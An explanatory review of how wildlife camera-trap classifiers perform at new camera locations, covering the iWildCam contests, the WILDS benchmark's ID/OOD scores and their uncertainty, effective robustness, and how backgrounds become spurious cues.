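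The metric was the mean columnwise root-mean-squared error, or MCRMSE. Let xᵢⱼ be the predicted number of animals of species j in burst i, and yᵢⱼ the true number. With n bursts and m species:

eⱼ = √( [ (x₁ⱼ − y₁ⱼ)² + … + (xₙⱼ − yₙⱼ)² ] / n )

MCRMSE = (e₁ + … + eₘ) / m

In an invented test with two species and 100 bursts, 99 bursts are empty and one shows six baboons. Predicting five baboons for that burst gives an error of √(1/100) = 0.1 for baboons and 0 for impala, so the MCRMSE is 0.05. Predicting no animals gives 0.6 for baboons and 0 for impala, for an MCRMSE of 0.3. Predicting five impala gives 0.6 for baboons and 0.5 for impala, for an MCRMSE of 0.55. Naming the wrong species therefore scores worse than predicting no animals, because the missing baboons and the false impala both add to the error.

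Beery and colleagues combined three simple counting rules with two sets of species predictions, one from their own 2020 baseline and one from Megvii's winning 2020 entry. For comparison, predicting zero everywhere gave an error of 0.0394:

| Counting rule | With the 2020 baseline's species | With the 2020 winner's species |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of boxes in any photo of the burst | 0.0589 | 0.0372 |
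| All boxes in the burst added up | 0.1755 | 0.1990 |
| One animal for each predicted species | 0.0406 | 0.0359 |

With the weaker classifier, every counting rule did worse than predicting no animals. Replacing only the species predictions with those of the better classifier cut the largest-number rule's error by 37%, one of the few comparisons in the contests where a single part changed. Even with the better classifier, assuming one animal per species beat counting the boxes. The metric somewhat exaggerates the better classifier's value because it counts each misidentified animal as two errors.

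Cunha, Colonna and dos Santos won the contest and published their method five years later in *Counting Animals in Camera-Traps Image Sequences without Count Labels* (2026). Their pipeline is close to the one from 2020. One EfficientNet-B2 network classifies the whole photo, the other classifies the most confident MegaDetector box, and the system combines their predictions using Megvii's weights. It assumes that each burst contains a single species and averages the species predictions over the non-empty photos. The count is the largest number of boxes with a confidence above 0.8 in any one photo. The team kept the whole-photo network because it was better at classifying herds.

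They trained these classifiers only on the camera-trap photos, without the iNaturalist images. For rare species, they grouped the classes by number of training images, so that the classifier compares rare species mainly with other rare species. They chose the settings using held-out locations and then retrained on all the training cameras.

The winning error was 0.0293278, compared with 0.0293786 for second place and 0.0308570 for third. Of 42 teams, only six beat the organisers' combination of Megvii's species predictions and the largest-number rule, and only eight beat the all-zero answer. The winner's error was 24% lower than that of the all-zero answer.

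Cunha and colleagues also published the scores of earlier versions of their entry:

| Version | Error | Rank it would have earned |
|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images, majority vote over the burst, box threshold 0.9 | 0.0314948 | 4th |
| Mirrored images added | 0.0305960 | 2nd |
| Average over the burst instead of a vote | 0.0294853 | 2nd |
| Box threshold 0.8 (final entry) | 0.0293278 | 1st |

The ranks are calculated from the final standings. Averaging the predictions instead of voting gave the largest reduction, 3.6%, followed by the mirrored images at 2.9%. Changing the threshold gave only 0.5%, but moved the entry from second place to first. The team did not publish a version without the crops or without the treatment of rare species, so the ablation does not measure the effect of the two parts that matter most for classification at new cameras.

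In 2022 the organisers dropped species identification and asked only for the number of animals, because the 2021 score had combined two difficult tasks and the results were hard to interpret. The 2022 contest therefore provides little evidence about recognising species at new cameras. The leading entries still relied on simple rules, such as taking the largest number of boxes in any photo as the count, as Cunha, Colonna and dos Santos (2026) note in *PuTR-CouT*, a second paper by the 2021 winners.

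### What a rank can and cannot show

A high rank shows that a complete system worked well on those test cameras under that year's metric. Kaggle computed the final ranking from a hidden part of the test set, which makes it hard to win by fitting the visible scores. But small differences in rank mean little. In 2021, about half of the test data was visible to entrants through their scores, and the rest was hidden. The team that finished second had a lower error than the winner on the visible half (0.0297 against 0.0301), but the winner led by 0.2% on the hidden half.

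The ranking is still more useful for comparing complete systems than for explaining their results. The top two entries in 2021 used the same network, EfficientNet-B2, with different versions of MegaDetector. The third-place entry combined three networks, two of them larger EfficientNets. The teams also differed in training, cropping and filtering of boxes, so the ranking doesn't show that larger networks do worse.

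In *PuTR-CouT*, Cunha and colleagues revised their winning entry in two steps. They first replaced the classifiers with newer ones based on Swin-B, a larger network design, and kept the old boxes for counting. This reduced the error by 12.4%, to 0.0257. They then replaced the boxes with those from a newer MegaDetector and used a confidence threshold of 0.4. This brought the error to 0.0239, which is 18.5% below the winning entry and the lowest they know of on this test. The classifier change accounts for the larger share of the improvement, but it covers the network, its training recipe and the boxes used to make its training crops.

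They also tried counting with a model that tracks each animal from photo to photo. It can report several species in one burst, but its best error on the hidden half was 0.0248, slightly worse than the largest-number rule with the same detector. Better species recognition and better boxes therefore improved the score more than tracking did, on a metric that heavily penalizes wrong species.

Entrants could also use the visible scores to choose between versions of their models. If Kaggle split the test data by photo or burst, the visible and hidden halves came from the same cameras, so a team that kept the best-scoring version was choosing its settings on the new cameras. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reject this oracle method. Its effect on the iWildCam scores is unknown, but it was probably small for teams that also used held-out training locations, as the 2021 winners did.

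The contests also did not score models on new photos from the training cameras. Schneider's 93.4% in 2018 and the 78% in 2020 are OOD scores without matching ID scores, so the drop between the two can't be calculated. A higher OOD score may come from a model that is better everywhere but whose score drops just as much at new locations.

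## Measuring the drop in the WILDS benchmark

Koh and colleagues made it possible to calculate the drop with iWildCam2020-WILDS, a version of the contest data with test photos from both old and new cameras. They reported that a standard model had a macro F1 of 47.0 out of 100 at old cameras and 31.0 at new ones. These scores are the usual reference for the size of the drop, but they are less reliable than reporting them to one decimal place implies.

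### Five sets of photos from 323 cameras

The dataset has 203,029 photos from 323 cameras in several countries. Each photo has one of 182 labels, including "empty". Koh and colleagues randomly chose 32 cameras for an out-of-distribution (OOD) validation set and 48 for the OOD test set. They then split the photos from the other 243 cameras by date, also at random, into a training set and two in-distribution (ID) sets.

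| Set | Photos | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 129,809 | 243 |
| ID validation | 7,314 | from the training cameras, other days |
| ID test | 8,154 | from the training cameras, other days |
| OOD validation | 14,961 | 32 others |
| OOD test | 42,791 | 48 others |

All photos from a burst are in the same set. If a camera's photos fell into only some of the three sets, usually because the camera had run for only a few days, the team moved them all to training. They also removed test photos of any class missing from the training set. Unseen species therefore cannot explain the drop here, though they could explain part of the drop in the Canadian test of six networks.

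The WILDS software package downloads the data, loads the sets and calculates the scores in a standard way. It labels the OOD sets "val" and "test" and the ID sets "id_val" and "id_test", so a score reported only as "test" on this benchmark normally comes from new cameras.

All the photos in the WILDS version come from the 2020 contest's training set, because the organisers had not released the test photos, which they wanted to reuse. Some cameras that Kaggle entrants trained on are therefore test cameras in WILDS, so scores from the two can't be compared. Koh and colleagues also adopted the organisers' corrections for 2021, which dropped an "unknown" class and removed photos taken indoors or with people in the background. The resulting dataset is nearly identical to the 2021 contest's training set, with 285 fewer photos.

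WILDS uses macro F1 instead of the contest's accuracy score, and it scores every photo separately, ignoring bursts. Its baselines don't use MegaDetector, although the leading contest entries did. Koh and colleagues left it out because its training photos are not public, which makes controlled experiments difficult, and because bounding boxes cost more to collect than species labels. They still accept entries that use it and mark them separately. A field project would probably use both the boxes and the bursts, so the WILDS baseline is a poor estimate of how well the best available system would do at a new camera. It is better suited to comparing ways of training a classifier.

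### The 2021 baseline

The baseline is a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Koh and colleagues trained it with ERM on photos resized to 448 by 448 pixels, for 12 epochs (passes through the training set). They tried three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. For each combination they kept the epoch with the best macro F1 on the OOD validation set, and then they chose the best combination the same way. They ran the training with three random seeds, which change the order of the photos and the network's starting values. The table gives the means, with standard deviations over the three runs in brackets:

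| Set | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ID validation | 48.8 (2.5) | 82.5% (0.8) |
| ID test | 47.0 (1.4) | 75.7% (0.3) |
| OOD validation | 37.4 (1.7) | 62.7% (2.4) |
| OOD test | 31.0 (1.3) | 71.6% (2.5) |

Macro F1 falls by 16.0 points, about a third of its value, from the ID test set to the OOD test set. Accuracy falls by only 4.1 points.

Most of that difference probably comes from how the two metrics weight the classes. Empty photos make up 34% of the dataset, and the nine most common animals, from ocellated turkey (8%) to cow (2%), make up another 35%. The other 172 classes share less than a third of the photos, but each counts as much as "empty" in macro F1 if it occurs in the test set.

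Suppose a test set has 100 classes, of which 30 common ones supply 98% of the photos and 70 rare ones the other 2%. To keep the arithmetic short, let recall and F1 be equal within each group. At old cameras the model scores 77% on the common classes and 34% on the rare ones. At new cameras it scores 74% and 13%. Then:

accuracy: 0.98 · 77 + 0.02 · 34 = 76.1% → 0.98 · 74 + 0.02 · 13 = 72.8%

macro F1: 0.30 · 77 + 0.70 · 34 = 46.9 → 0.30 · 74 + 0.70 · 13 = 31.3

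These invented figures come close to the real ones. The large loss on rare classes accounts for nearly all of the fall in macro F1 and for 0.4 points of the fall in accuracy. Real classes don't divide into two groups, so the example shows only that a large loss on rare classes can produce both drops at once.

The accuracy gap adds about 410 wrong labels to correct in every 10,000 photos, which is tolerable. The macro F1 gap means that the labels for many species are much less reliable than a project would expect from a test at the old cameras.

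### How solid the 16 points are

Koh and colleagues recommend keeping the test images the same and changing the training set. They made this comparison on the tumour-detection dataset in WILDS, where the domains are hospitals. Moving one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. Much of the drop therefore came from having no training slides from that hospital.

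*WILDS: A Benchmark of in-the-Wild Distribution Shifts* does not measure the iWildCam drop on a fixed test set. Its macro F1 scores of 47.0 at the training locations and 31.0 at new ones come from one model tested on two sets of photos, which contain different classes. The paper relies on the random split to balance the two sets and argues that the gap is large enough to survive a stricter comparison. But it also reports substantial variation between the sets and calls for future work to measure the gap with a fixed test set.

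The four rows of the baseline table give some idea of how much the choice of photos affects the scores. The two ID sets come from the same cameras on different days, yet their accuracies differ by 6.8 points, more than the 4.1-point drop from the ID test set to the OOD test set. Accuracy is 8.9 points lower on OOD validation than on OOD test, but macro F1 is higher. Koh and colleagues attribute the accuracy difference partly to a smaller share of empty photos at the 32 validation cameras, and the macro F1 difference partly to which species occur in each set.

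Comparing each ID set with each OOD set gives four estimates of the drop:

| Comparison | Drop in macro F1 | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ID test to OOD test | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| ID test to OOD validation | 9.6 | 13.0 |
| ID validation to OOD test | 17.8 | 10.9 |
| ID validation to OOD validation | 11.4 | 19.8 |

All eight differences are positive, which is good evidence that a drop exists, but its size is less certain. The largest macro F1 estimate is nearly twice the smallest. The largest of the four accuracy estimates is nearly five times the smallest, which is the one usually reported. The drops to the OOD validation set are probably a little too small, because the team chose the model's settings on that set.

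The random assignment also balances the two sides less well than one might expect with 323 cameras, because the number of photos per camera ranges from 1 to 8,494, with a median of 194. A camera with 4,000 photos would make up more than 9% of the OOD test set, and its share of empty photos could move the accuracy by several points.

Labelling errors also limit the scores models can reach. When a whole burst of photos has one species label, a model that correctly answers "empty" for the last frame is marked wrong. Koh and colleagues consider these errors equally common at old and new cameras, in which case they should lower both scores without creating a gap.

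In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested about 130 models on the benchmark and reduced this noise by scoring only photos labelled "empty" and those in which MegaDetector had found an animal with a confidence of at least 0.95. This made the relationship between ID and OOD scores only slightly tighter. Their filter could not remove the opposite error, a photo labelled "empty" that does contain an animal. Fergus found such photos when he checked his British test set by eye, and they lower the score of every model that detects the animal.

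The ID score may also be somewhat too high. In the first release of the dataset, Koh's team split individual photos at random, so training and ID test photos could come from the same burst. They split the photos by date in the next version, the one described here, but Miller and colleagues point out that near-duplicates remain, particularly empty photos that one camera took at similar times of day.

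### Choosing which version of a model to report

A training run produces many versions of a model, and researchers have to choose one. Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Baselines in the Wild*, reran the official code to find out how much that choice matters. The official code compares versions once per epoch, or about every 8,100 training steps, but they compared them every 1,000 steps. The best accuracy on the OOD validation set rose from 64.7% to 66.6% and the best macro F1 from 36.2 to 38.3, with no change to how the model was trained.

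Some of that gain may be luck, because it comes from picking the best of nearly 100 versions, while the official procedure picks the best of 12. The highest of 100 noisy scores will tend to exceed the highest of 12 even if all the versions are equally good, so only a separate test set can show whether the chosen version is really better.

They also chose one version by accuracy and another by macro F1, from the same runs:

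| Version with the best | OOD validation accuracy | OOD validation macro F1 | OOD test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD validation accuracy | 66.6% | 36.6 | 68.6% |
| OOD validation macro F1 | 64.1% | 38.3 | 69.0% |

A paper that reported the first row's accuracy next to the second row's macro F1 would be combining results from two different models. The last column is more worrying because a lead of 2.5 points in validation accuracy became a deficit of 0.4 points on the test set. Both versions also beat Koh's published baseline in validation accuracy but fell below its 71.6% on the test set, though that shortfall is close to the spread between seeds. As Irie and colleagues explain, the validation cameras differ from the test cameras just as the training cameras do. A method that works at the 32 validation cameras may not work at the 48 test cameras, and researchers can check it only on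 the 32 while they develop it.

Koh and colleagues also tried choosing settings on photos from the old cameras, the ID validation set. These settings gave an OOD test macro F1 of 29.8, against 31.0 for settings chosen on the OOD validation set, with almost the same ID score (47.2 and 47.0). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that ID validation led to better OOD scores on other image collections. Koh and colleagues suggest that the number of domains may explain the disagreement, since their datasets tend to have many similar domains, while the earlier ones tend to have a few very different ones, such as cartoons and photos. The iWildCam result hardly settles the question, because the difference of 1.2 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 1.3.

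Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a training method is incomplete without a rule for choosing the final model. This matters on iWildCam, where the validation set, the metric and how often the model is checked can each change a score by one or two points, as much as many proposed methods gain.

On the satellite-image dataset in WILDS, Irie and colleagues used smaller batches, a higher learning rate and more frequent checks, and plain ERM's accuracy in its worst region rose from 31.4% to 34.8%. A method designed specifically for shifts between domains had scored 34.6%.

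### How large a gain has to be

The standard deviations in the baseline table allow a rough calculation. Suppose two methods each have three runs, and the macro F1 of each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.3, as ERM's does on the OOD test set. The standard error of the difference between their means is

√(1.3²/3 + 1.3²/3) ≈ 1.06

With three runs for each of two methods, the difference between them must be at least about 2.8 standard errors, or 3 points, to be significant at the usual 95% level. This threshold falls to about 1.9 points with five runs per method and about 1.2 with ten. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 2.5, so with three runs per method, a difference in accuracy must be at least about 5.7 points to be significant, which is more than the whole drop between the two test sets.

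CORAL, a method that makes features more alike across cameras, beat ERM by 1.8 points in Koh's experiments, but by this standard that does not establish an improvement. A one-point gain in a paper with three runs per method would not establish one either. More runs are the obvious remedy, but one ERM run takes about seven hours on an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, according to the WILDS package page, so ten runs of each of two methods would take roughly 140 hours.

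The calculation covers only the luck of the random seed. The test photos add another source of error, which Miller and colleagues estimated for macro F1. For a class with n photos, they take the 95% confidence interval around a score of 50% in n independent trials and call half its width δ. With C classes, the interval for macro F1 is

mean F1 ± (mean δ) / √C

δ is about 31 points for a class with 10 photos and about 10 points for a class with 100. If a test set had 100 classes of 10 photos each, macro F1 would be uncertain by about 3 points either way. Many classes in the real test set have 10 photos or fewer.

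Miller and colleagues consider their intervals somewhat too wide for single classes, but the intervals may be too narrow in one respect. The formula treats each photo as an independent trial, although five frames of the same ocelot are closer to one trial than to five. The same team showed how much this can matter in an artificial test on small pictures of cats and aeroplanes. They built test sets of 10,000 pictures by altering copies of a smaller number of originals. With very few originals, the models' scores on the new data scattered widely around their trend. The scatter shrank once the sets contained hundreds of originals.

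One way to account for bursts is to resample whole cameras, a method called a cluster bootstrap. A program draws cameras from the test set at random, with replacement, until it has as many as before. It scores their pooled photos and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the scores form a 95% confidence interval. Fergus used this method in his 2026 test of an African species model, which correctly labelled 90.1% of photos from outside its training data, with an interval from 89.4% to 90.8%. The method works less well for macro F1 with very rare species, because many of the resampled sets will lack a species that only one camera photographed. Miller and colleagues rejected a bootstrap over photos for the same reason.

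The choice of cameras affects two methods tested on the same 48 cameras in much the same way, so this uncertainty matters less for ranking the methods than for predicting how either will perform elsewhere. A 3-point gain in macro F1 across several runs, with the same selection rule for both methods, is probably real on the WILDS test cameras, but it is much less certain that the gain would be the same size at another 48 cameras.

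### Effective robustness

The gap between ID and OOD scores is a poor target because a method can shrink it by making the model worse at old cameras. The OOD score alone, which the contests use, may be high only because a model is better everywhere. *Effective robustness* is designed to address these problems. It is the amount by which a model's OOD score exceeds the score expected from its ID score.

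The expectation comes from a trend line. Researchers train many ordinary models and plot each one's OOD score against its ID score. Miller and colleagues first stretch both axes with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, because the points then lie closer to a straight line. With a slope a and an intercept b fitted to those points:

expected OOD = Φ( a · Φ⁻¹(ID) + b )

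effective robustness = actual OOD − expected OOD

Suppose the line has a slope of 1 and passes through the WILDS baseline. Since Φ⁻¹(0.47) is −0.075 and Φ⁻¹(0.31) is −0.496, the intercept b is −0.421. A better model with an ID score of 55 would then have an expected OOD score of Φ(0.126 − 0.421), or 38.4. If it scores exactly that, it beats the baseline by more than 7 points at new cameras but has an effective robustness of zero, and its gap of 16.6 points is slightly wider than the baseline's 16. If it scores 42, its effective robustness is 3.6 points. A poor model with an ID score of 40 would have an expected OOD score of 25, and its 15-point gap would be narrower than either.

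The measure also works when the two test sets aren't equally hard. If the 48 test cameras happen to be difficult, every model's OOD score falls, and the line falls too.

Miller and colleagues tested how ID and OOD scores are related on iWildCam by training ten network designs with varying learning rates and weight decay, some from ImageNet-pretrained weights and others from random weights. In both groups, models with higher ID scores tended to have higher OOD scores, but the relationship was looser than on the other datasets where they found a trend. The r² was 0.881 for the 66 pretrained models and 0.536 for the 63 models trained from scratch, compared with at least 0.94 on those other datasets. The wide error margins of macro F1 may explain part of the scatter.

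The pretrained models did better at both old and new cameras and followed a different line from the models trained from scratch. On satellite images, both groups followed the same line. The team conjectures that ImageNet's photos show animals and objects from more viewpoints than a few hundred fixed cameras do, which would help at a camera with a new angle. Satellite images are always taken from directly overhead, so varied viewpoints would help little there. The team did not test this explanation.

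Pretrained models trained with weight decay also tended to lie above the line for those trained without it, so they had positive effective robustness relative to that line. But the best models at both old and new cameras used no weight decay. A project that chose its classifier by effective robustness alone could therefore end up with one that performs worse at both.

Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory of why such lines occur at all. There are two classes, and each image is a list of d numbers scattered around the average for its class, +μ or −μ, with standard deviation σ. At the new location the average becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. For any linear classifier whose training was independent of Δ, with probability at least 1 − p:

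| Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) − (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) | ≤ (β/γσ) · √(2 ln(2/p) / d)

The right-hand side shrinks as d, the number of values per image, grows, so when d is large all such classifiers lie close to one line with slope α/γ. A weaker signal (α below 1) or more noise (γ above 1) makes the line flatter and the loss larger. Pretraining can move a classifier off this line, because the extra photos may contain information about Δ. The theory covers accuracy with two classes, so it is at most an analogy for macro F1 with 182 classes, but it fits the finding that extra data from elsewhere changed the line on iWildCam.

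The linear trend between ID and OOD scores also depends on how the ID test set was made. When Miller's team repeated the experiment on the dataset's first release, which split images from the same burst between training and test, the trend nearly disappeared. The pretrained models all had high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely. Those runs also used smaller images and slightly different training settings, but the team is confident that the split was the main cause.

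Whether a model shows effective robustness on iWildCam therefore depends on which models the line is fitted to. A newly pretrained network may look robust compared with models trained from scratch but not compared with other pretrained models. Even against the better-fitting line, an advantage of a point or two would be hard to distinguish from the models' scatter around it.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

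Recent papers still use the benchmark, but they don't always describe the same data. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) gives about 201,399 training photos from 323 locations and 60,029 test photos from 91 others. Those figures are close to the 2021 contest's, whereas WILDS has only 323 cameras across all its sets. The paper also reports accuracy instead of macro F1. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) refers to the official splits but lists 323,847 photos, about 120,000 more than WILDS contains. Either the descriptions are wrong or the scores come from other photos, so the results can't safely be compared with the 2021 baseline.

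*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the official protocol more closely. It uses the five sets, chooses models on the OOD validation set and reports macro F1 on the OOD test set. Its set-up is lighter than the official one, which uses high-resolution photos, so its scores are more useful for comparing the methods it tests than for measuring progress since 2021.

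Which method ranks first depends on the metric. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) reports averages over five seeds, in which ARM-CML has the highest macro F1 (14.74, with 54.08% accuracy) and the paper's own method, LADDER, has the highest accuracy (61.71%). An ecologist who cares about rare species would choose ARM-CML, and one who wants fewer labels to correct would choose LADDER. But even ARM-CML's macro F1 is less than half of the 31.0 that a plain ResNet-50 reached in 2021, so the comparison doesn't show that either method would improve a classifier that already performs at that level.

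## Backgrounds and lighting as causes of failure

The WILDS scores measure how much worse a classifier does at new cameras but don't identify the cause. Most explanations begin with the background, which barely changes at any one camera. Beery and colleagues treated a new environment as a new background and new overall lighting. Both change at once at a new location, so their effects are hard to separate.

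### How the scene comes to predict the species

Each camera photographs few species. Irie and colleagues found that each of the 323 cameras in the WILDS data has between 1 and 24 of the dataset's 182 classes. Half of the cameras have fewer than 5 classes, and about three-quarters have no more than 10. At a camera with one class, the background predicts the label perfectly.

These counts probably overstate the problem a little, because many of the cameras took few photos and so had little chance to record many species. The cameras that supply most of the training photos probably have more classes than the typical camera, though one or two species are often much more common than the others.

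Suppose camera A, at the waterhole, took 900 of the 1,000 impala photos in a training set. ERM works through the photos in small steps:

1. The network turns a photo into a list of numbers, its features. After pretraining on ImageNet, some features respond to fur or horns and others to water, tree trunks or sky.
2. The network gives each species a score, which is a weighted sum of the features, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.
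3. The training program changes the weights to make the correct label more probable. For an impala photo, it raises the impala weight of every active feature, in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network already gives to impala. The label contains no information about which pixels belong to the animal, so the weight on muddy water rises along with the weight on horns.
4. Muddy water appears in all 900 waterhole photos. Horns appear in fewer, because female impala have none and many animals stand far off or face away. The weight on mud therefore grows faster.
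5. Once the mud alone gives impala a probability of 0.95, the change for each such photo is only a twentieth of its full size, and little pressure remains to learn what an impala looks like.

If a classifier has learned to treat mud as evidence for impala, it will give an impala on a dry, sandy riverbed a lower impala score and may choose another species. At a new waterhole, the mud can lead it to label a warthog "impala". An in-distribution (ID) test would reveal neither problem, because its photos show the same mud as the training photos.

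*A deep active learning system for species identification and counting* (2019) gives this explanation for the poor transfer of whole-image classifiers and cites the weaker Canadian results of Tabak and colleagues as its example. The explanation is based on how training works, and the Canadian test did not separate the effect of the background from the effects of other differences in Canada.

### What one trained classifier responded to

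Miao, Gaynor and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Insights and approaches using deep learning to classify wildlife*, which examines the internal workings of a camera-trap classifier. They started with 111,467 photos of the 20 most common species in Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique, set some aside for testing, and trained VGG-16 on the rest. It labelled 87.5% of the test photos correctly.

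For each species, researchers identified the five neurons in the network's last convolutional layer whose activity carried the most information about whether a photo showed that species. They then cut out the nine small patches of photos to which each neuron responded most strongly. Most patches showed parts of animals, such as a civet's spots, an elephant's trunk or a nyala's white stripes.

Some neurons responded to scenery. The most informative neuron for porcupines responded to palm plants, which appear in most of the porcupine training photos, and the second most informative responded to quills. A ResNet-50 trained on the same data also had a feature for the palms. For reedbuck, a kind of antelope, the image patches for the fourth most informative neuron nearly all showed the same piece of background, because one camera had taken many of the reedbuck photos.

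The classifier found 89.2% of the porcupines, even though one of its neurons responded to palms. A background shortcut should work in this test, because Miao and colleagues split the photos at random, so the same cameras and palms appear in both training and test photos. Familiar backgrounds don't guarantee high accuracy, though, since the classifier scored only 54.3% on reedbuck, its lowest result for any species.

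They also used Guided Grad-CAM, a saliency method that marks the pixels that contributed most to the classifier's decision on a single photo. For baboons it marked faces and tails, and for impala the black streaks on the rear and the contrast between dark back and white belly. The overlap between the marked areas and the features people use to identify each species averaged 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classifier had therefore learned a good deal about the animals as well as the palms.

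A neuron that responds to palms may not determine the classifier's prediction, since the classifier might still recognise a porcupine on bare ground by its quills. The study also did not test the classifier at new cameras, so it cannot link the palm neuron to any loss of accuracy.

A background-only test would measure more directly how much a classifier relies on the background. The tester removes the animal from each photo and checks how often the model still gives the right answer. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) applies such a test to models that recognise individual jaguars. Blanking out the jaguar leaves a hole whose outline still gives the model information about the animal, so the paper fills the hole with plausible scenery from an image generator. It then divides the model's score on these photos by its score on the jaguar alone. For most models, this ratio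 was lower than when the hole was left unfilled. A species classifier would gain even more from the hole, because an animal's outline can reveal its species.

*The PanAf-FGBG Dataset* (2025) pairs each wildlife video with a real video of the same background without animals. Its models classify behaviour, such as feeding or climbing, rather than species. Subtracting the background from the input was highly effective for a two-dimensional ResNet-50, but it did not improve a three-dimensional version or a video transformer. How much a model depends on the background may vary with its design, so a result from one network may not hold for all species classifiers.

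### Spurious and robust backgrounds

If porcupines in Gorongosa prefer palm thickets, palms will also help a classifier recognize them at new cameras in the park. But if the palms just happened to stand in front of the cameras that porcupines passed, relying on them will lead to errors at new cameras.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, build this distinction into a mathematical model. They treat a photo as a combination of four kinds of feature:

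| Feature | Predicts the species at new cameras? | Differs between cameras? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, x_obj | Yes | No | The animal's stripes |
| Noise, x_noise | No | No | Whether the animal faces left or right |
| Robust background, x_robust | Yes | Yes | Savanna or forest |
| Spurious background, x_spu | No | Yes | Two trees in view or three |

To analyse the model, Gao and colleagues replace the species label with a number y, which one can imagine as a score that is high for forest animals and low for grassland animals. Each camera d has hidden attributes, μ_robust(d) for its habitat and μ_spu(d) for its incidental details, drawn independently of each other:

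μ_robust(d) ~ N(0, τ²I)  and  μ_spu(d) ~ N(0, τ²I)

N(m, v) is a normal distribution with mean m and variance v, and I means that the components vary independently. Photos from one camera scatter around that camera's attributes, while the other two features have the same distribution everywhere:

x_robust ~ N(μ_robust(d), σ²I)  and  x_spu ~ N(μ_spu(d), σ²I)

x_obj ~ N(0, I)  and  x_noise ~ N(0, I)

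The label depends on the animal and on the true habitat, plus a random error ε:

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust(d) + ε

τ² measures how much cameras differ from one another, and σ² measures how much photos from one camera differ. Their ratio, γ² = τ²/σ², is typically above 1, because two photos from the same camera tend to look more alike than photos from different cameras.

Each photo gives the classifier only a noisy version, x_robust, of the habitat μ_robust(d), so any other feature that reveals the habitat will reduce its training error. Over all possible cameras, the incidental details are unrelated to habitat, but a training set contains only D cameras, each with one fixed pair of habitat and details. The model can learn these D pairs and infer the habitat from the details. Another 10,000 photos from the forest track would allow a more precise estimate of its pair but add no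 new pairs, so the spurious correlation persists even with unlimited photos per camera.

### An example with three cameras

Suppose the label y is tree cover, a habitat attribute, and the camera's tilt is incidental. The installer happened to tilt the grassland camera down and the forest camera up. Camera D is a new camera at a tree-lined riverbed.

| Camera | Tree cover | Tilt | True y |
|---|---|---|---|
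| B, grassland | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A, waterhole | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C, forest track | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| D, riverbed (new) | +1 | −1 | +1 |

Let σ² be 1/3. With unlimited photos from A, B and C, the linear model with the smallest average squared error gives tree cover and tilt a weight of 0.4 each. It uses both because two noisy readings of the same quantity give a more accurate estimate than one. A model that can't use tilt gives tree cover a weight of 0.67.

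| Model | Squared error at A, B and C | Average prediction at D (true value 1) | Squared error at D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree cover and tilt | 0.13 | 0 | 1.11 |
| Tree cover only | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.26 |

The model that uses tilt scores better on every test at the old cameras but fails at the riverbed, where the two cues cancel out. More photos from A, B and C would not help, since the calculation already assumes an unlimited number. Adding a camera in open grassland that happens to tilt up would help by lowering the weight on tilt from 0.4 to 0.075 and raising the weight on tree cover to 0.675, which makes the average prediction at D 0.6.

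A single incidental attribute would match tree cover perfectly only by chance. But a real background has many such attributes, including the position of every trunk and rock. With only three cameras, a weighted mix of almost any three of them can reproduce tree cover exactly, so there will always be some mix for the model to rely on.

### How many cameras the theory demands

Theorem 1 of Gao and colleagues turns this into a minimum error. Let p be the number of background features, robust and spurious together. If there are fewer training cameras than background features, a model trained in the standard way has an expected squared error at new cameras that exceeds the best achievable by at least

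[ τ²γ² ‖β_robust‖² / (1 + γ²) ] · (1 − D/p)

The part in square brackets is the extra error of a model that ignores the background. Under the theorem, standard training on too few cameras loses at least a fixed share of the reduction in error that habitat information could have provided, and this share shrinks only in proportion to the number of cameras added. The formula doesn't include the number of photos.

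D training cameras supply D points in a p-dimensional space. When D is smaller than p, there are directions in which all the training cameras are the same. The training data therefore provide no evidence about how much weight those directions should have, and the model assigns them zero weight.

In their simulations, Gao and colleagues use 5 robust features, 500 spurious ones and γ² = 10. With the 243 training cameras in WILDS, the last factor would be 1 − 243/505, or 52%, so the model would still leave at least half of the habitat's contribution unused. If training scrambles the spurious features, the effective number of features, p, drops from 505 to 5. The extra error then falls roughly as (log D)/D once the number of cameras, D, is large enough.

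The theory is consistent with the Caltech study, in which the last doubling of photos per camera and the increase from two training locations to ten barely changed the error at new locations. With 505 background features, going from two cameras to ten would lower the minimum error by only 1.6%. But the value of p for real photos is unknown, and other explanations could also account for a flat curve over so short a range. The model is also linear, predicts a number instead of one of 182 classes, and assumes that habitat and incidental details are independent. It explains well why adding cameras should help more than adding photos, but it cannot predict how many points of macro F1 a given number of cameras will add.

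### When removing the background hurts

Removing a misleading background does not work in the linear model, because it removes the habitat along with the tilt. Theorem 4 shows that a model trained to ignore every feature that differs between cameras has the full extra error in the square brackets above, no matter how many cameras supply training photos.

The size of that loss depends on how often the animal alone is enough to identify the species. Gao and colleagues show iWildCam photos in which the animal is so dark, distant, blurred, hidden or well camouflaged that even a person can hardly see it. A blurred spotted cat could be an ocelot or a serval, but if the foliage is that of a Guatemalan forest, it is an ocelot, since servals live in Africa. In the theory's terms, x_obj helps little in classifying such a photo, while x_robust rules out most of the 182 classes.

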